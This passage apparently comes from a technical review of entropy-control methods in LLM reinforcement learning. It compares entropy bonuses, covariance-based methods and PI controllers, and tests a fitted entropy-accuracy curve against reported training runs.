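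Two other papers control entropy through the same balance between successes and failures. *EntroPIC* (2025) adjusts the loss weights of positive and negative samples with a proportional-integral controller, which responds to the current distance from the target entropy and the accumulated error. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) selects which responses enter the gradient, so that developers can schedule entropy as they would a learning rate. Unlike Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both methods measure entropy and correct it.

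### Testing the trade-off between entropy and accuracy

Jin and colleagues' run with a target of 0.366 kept entropy near its starting level, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% before training to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% with GRPO. This result directly tests the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, R = −a exp(H) + b. If accuracy depended on entropy through that curve, it could not improve while entropy stayed constant.

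The untrained model has an average accuracy of 20.4% at an entropy of 0.366 nats, and the GRPO run has 45.0% at 0.018 nats. Fitting the curve to these two points gives a = 58 and b = 104. The table shows the size of the discrepancy by comparing three other runs with this curve.

| Run | Entropy | Accuracy predicted by the curve | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 25.0 | 45.4 |
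| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 32.5 | 45.0 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 4.6 | 44.0 |

Errors of 12 to 39 points are far too large to be explained by fitting the curve to only two points, or by any difference in entropy between the best-scoring checkpoint and the end of the run. Training without positive advantages is an even clearer counterexample, as Qwen's accuracy more than doubled while its entropy rose from 0.366 to 0.884 nats. *Addressing Performance Saturation* also concludes from theory that training accuracy can improve with stable or rising entropy if successful responses don't contribute to the gradient.

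The fit can still hold for runs without intervention, but a model doesn't have to give up entropy to gain accuracy.

The results don't show that higher entropy is better, either. Across the Qwen runs, Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy of −0.15 to 0.42 on the five mathematics sets and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench. On the mathematics sets, entropy was more closely related to pass@64, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.59. *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* proposes that the effect of entropy depends on how much the distributions of successful and failed responses differ, which could explain why some studies favour raising entropy and others lowering it.

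### The argument that bonuses bias the solution

Lei and Baehr (2026) argue in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning* that a global entropy bonus adds a persistent bias at every position, which changes where training settles and leads to a worse policy. They say covariance methods affect only a few tokens, and that their bias disappears in the long run if the regularisation coefficient gradually falls to zero.

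The first half of the argument is sound for a fixed bonus, which keeps moving probability towards other tokens even when the policy already answers every training problem correctly. This does the most harm when a task leaves little room for variation. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* shows that maximising entropy caused failures on control tasks that needed precise actions. Proofs and programs probably contain many positions where few continuations work, alongside others where several are equally good.

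An entropy bonus can be reduced over time, so comparing a constant bonus with a covariance penalty that fades covers only one way of using a bonus. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) proves that, for a class of control problems, the value of the best policy with an entropy term approaches the best possible value as the coefficient goes to zero. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the term speeds up convergence but introduces an error, which the paper calculates. It also shows that the overall error of regularised natural policy gradient can shrink exponentially in the square root of the number of iterations. The bias from an entropy bonus is therefore a reason to reduce the bonus over time, but doesn't by itself favour covariance methods.

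The published versions of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov don't meet Lei and Baehr's condition either, since their settings stay fixed during training. KL-Cov has a better safeguard than annealing, because once the policy stops changing, it is identical to its rollout policy and the penalty has no gradient, whatever its weight. A real run never stops changing completely, though, because every batch is a new random sample. Clip-Cov lacks this safeguard. On problems the model still sometimes fails, it keeps removing part of the gradient that would suppress unlikely tokens, which can shift the point where training settles.

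The long-run solution may matter little in practice, because developers stop these runs after hundreds or a few thousand updates, usually while the policy is still changing. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the bonus with the higher entropy target matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy in mathematics, so any bias was too small to show up in that average. The bonus with the lower target did worse, whereas it should have done better if bias from the bonus were the main problem, because it needed less entropy.
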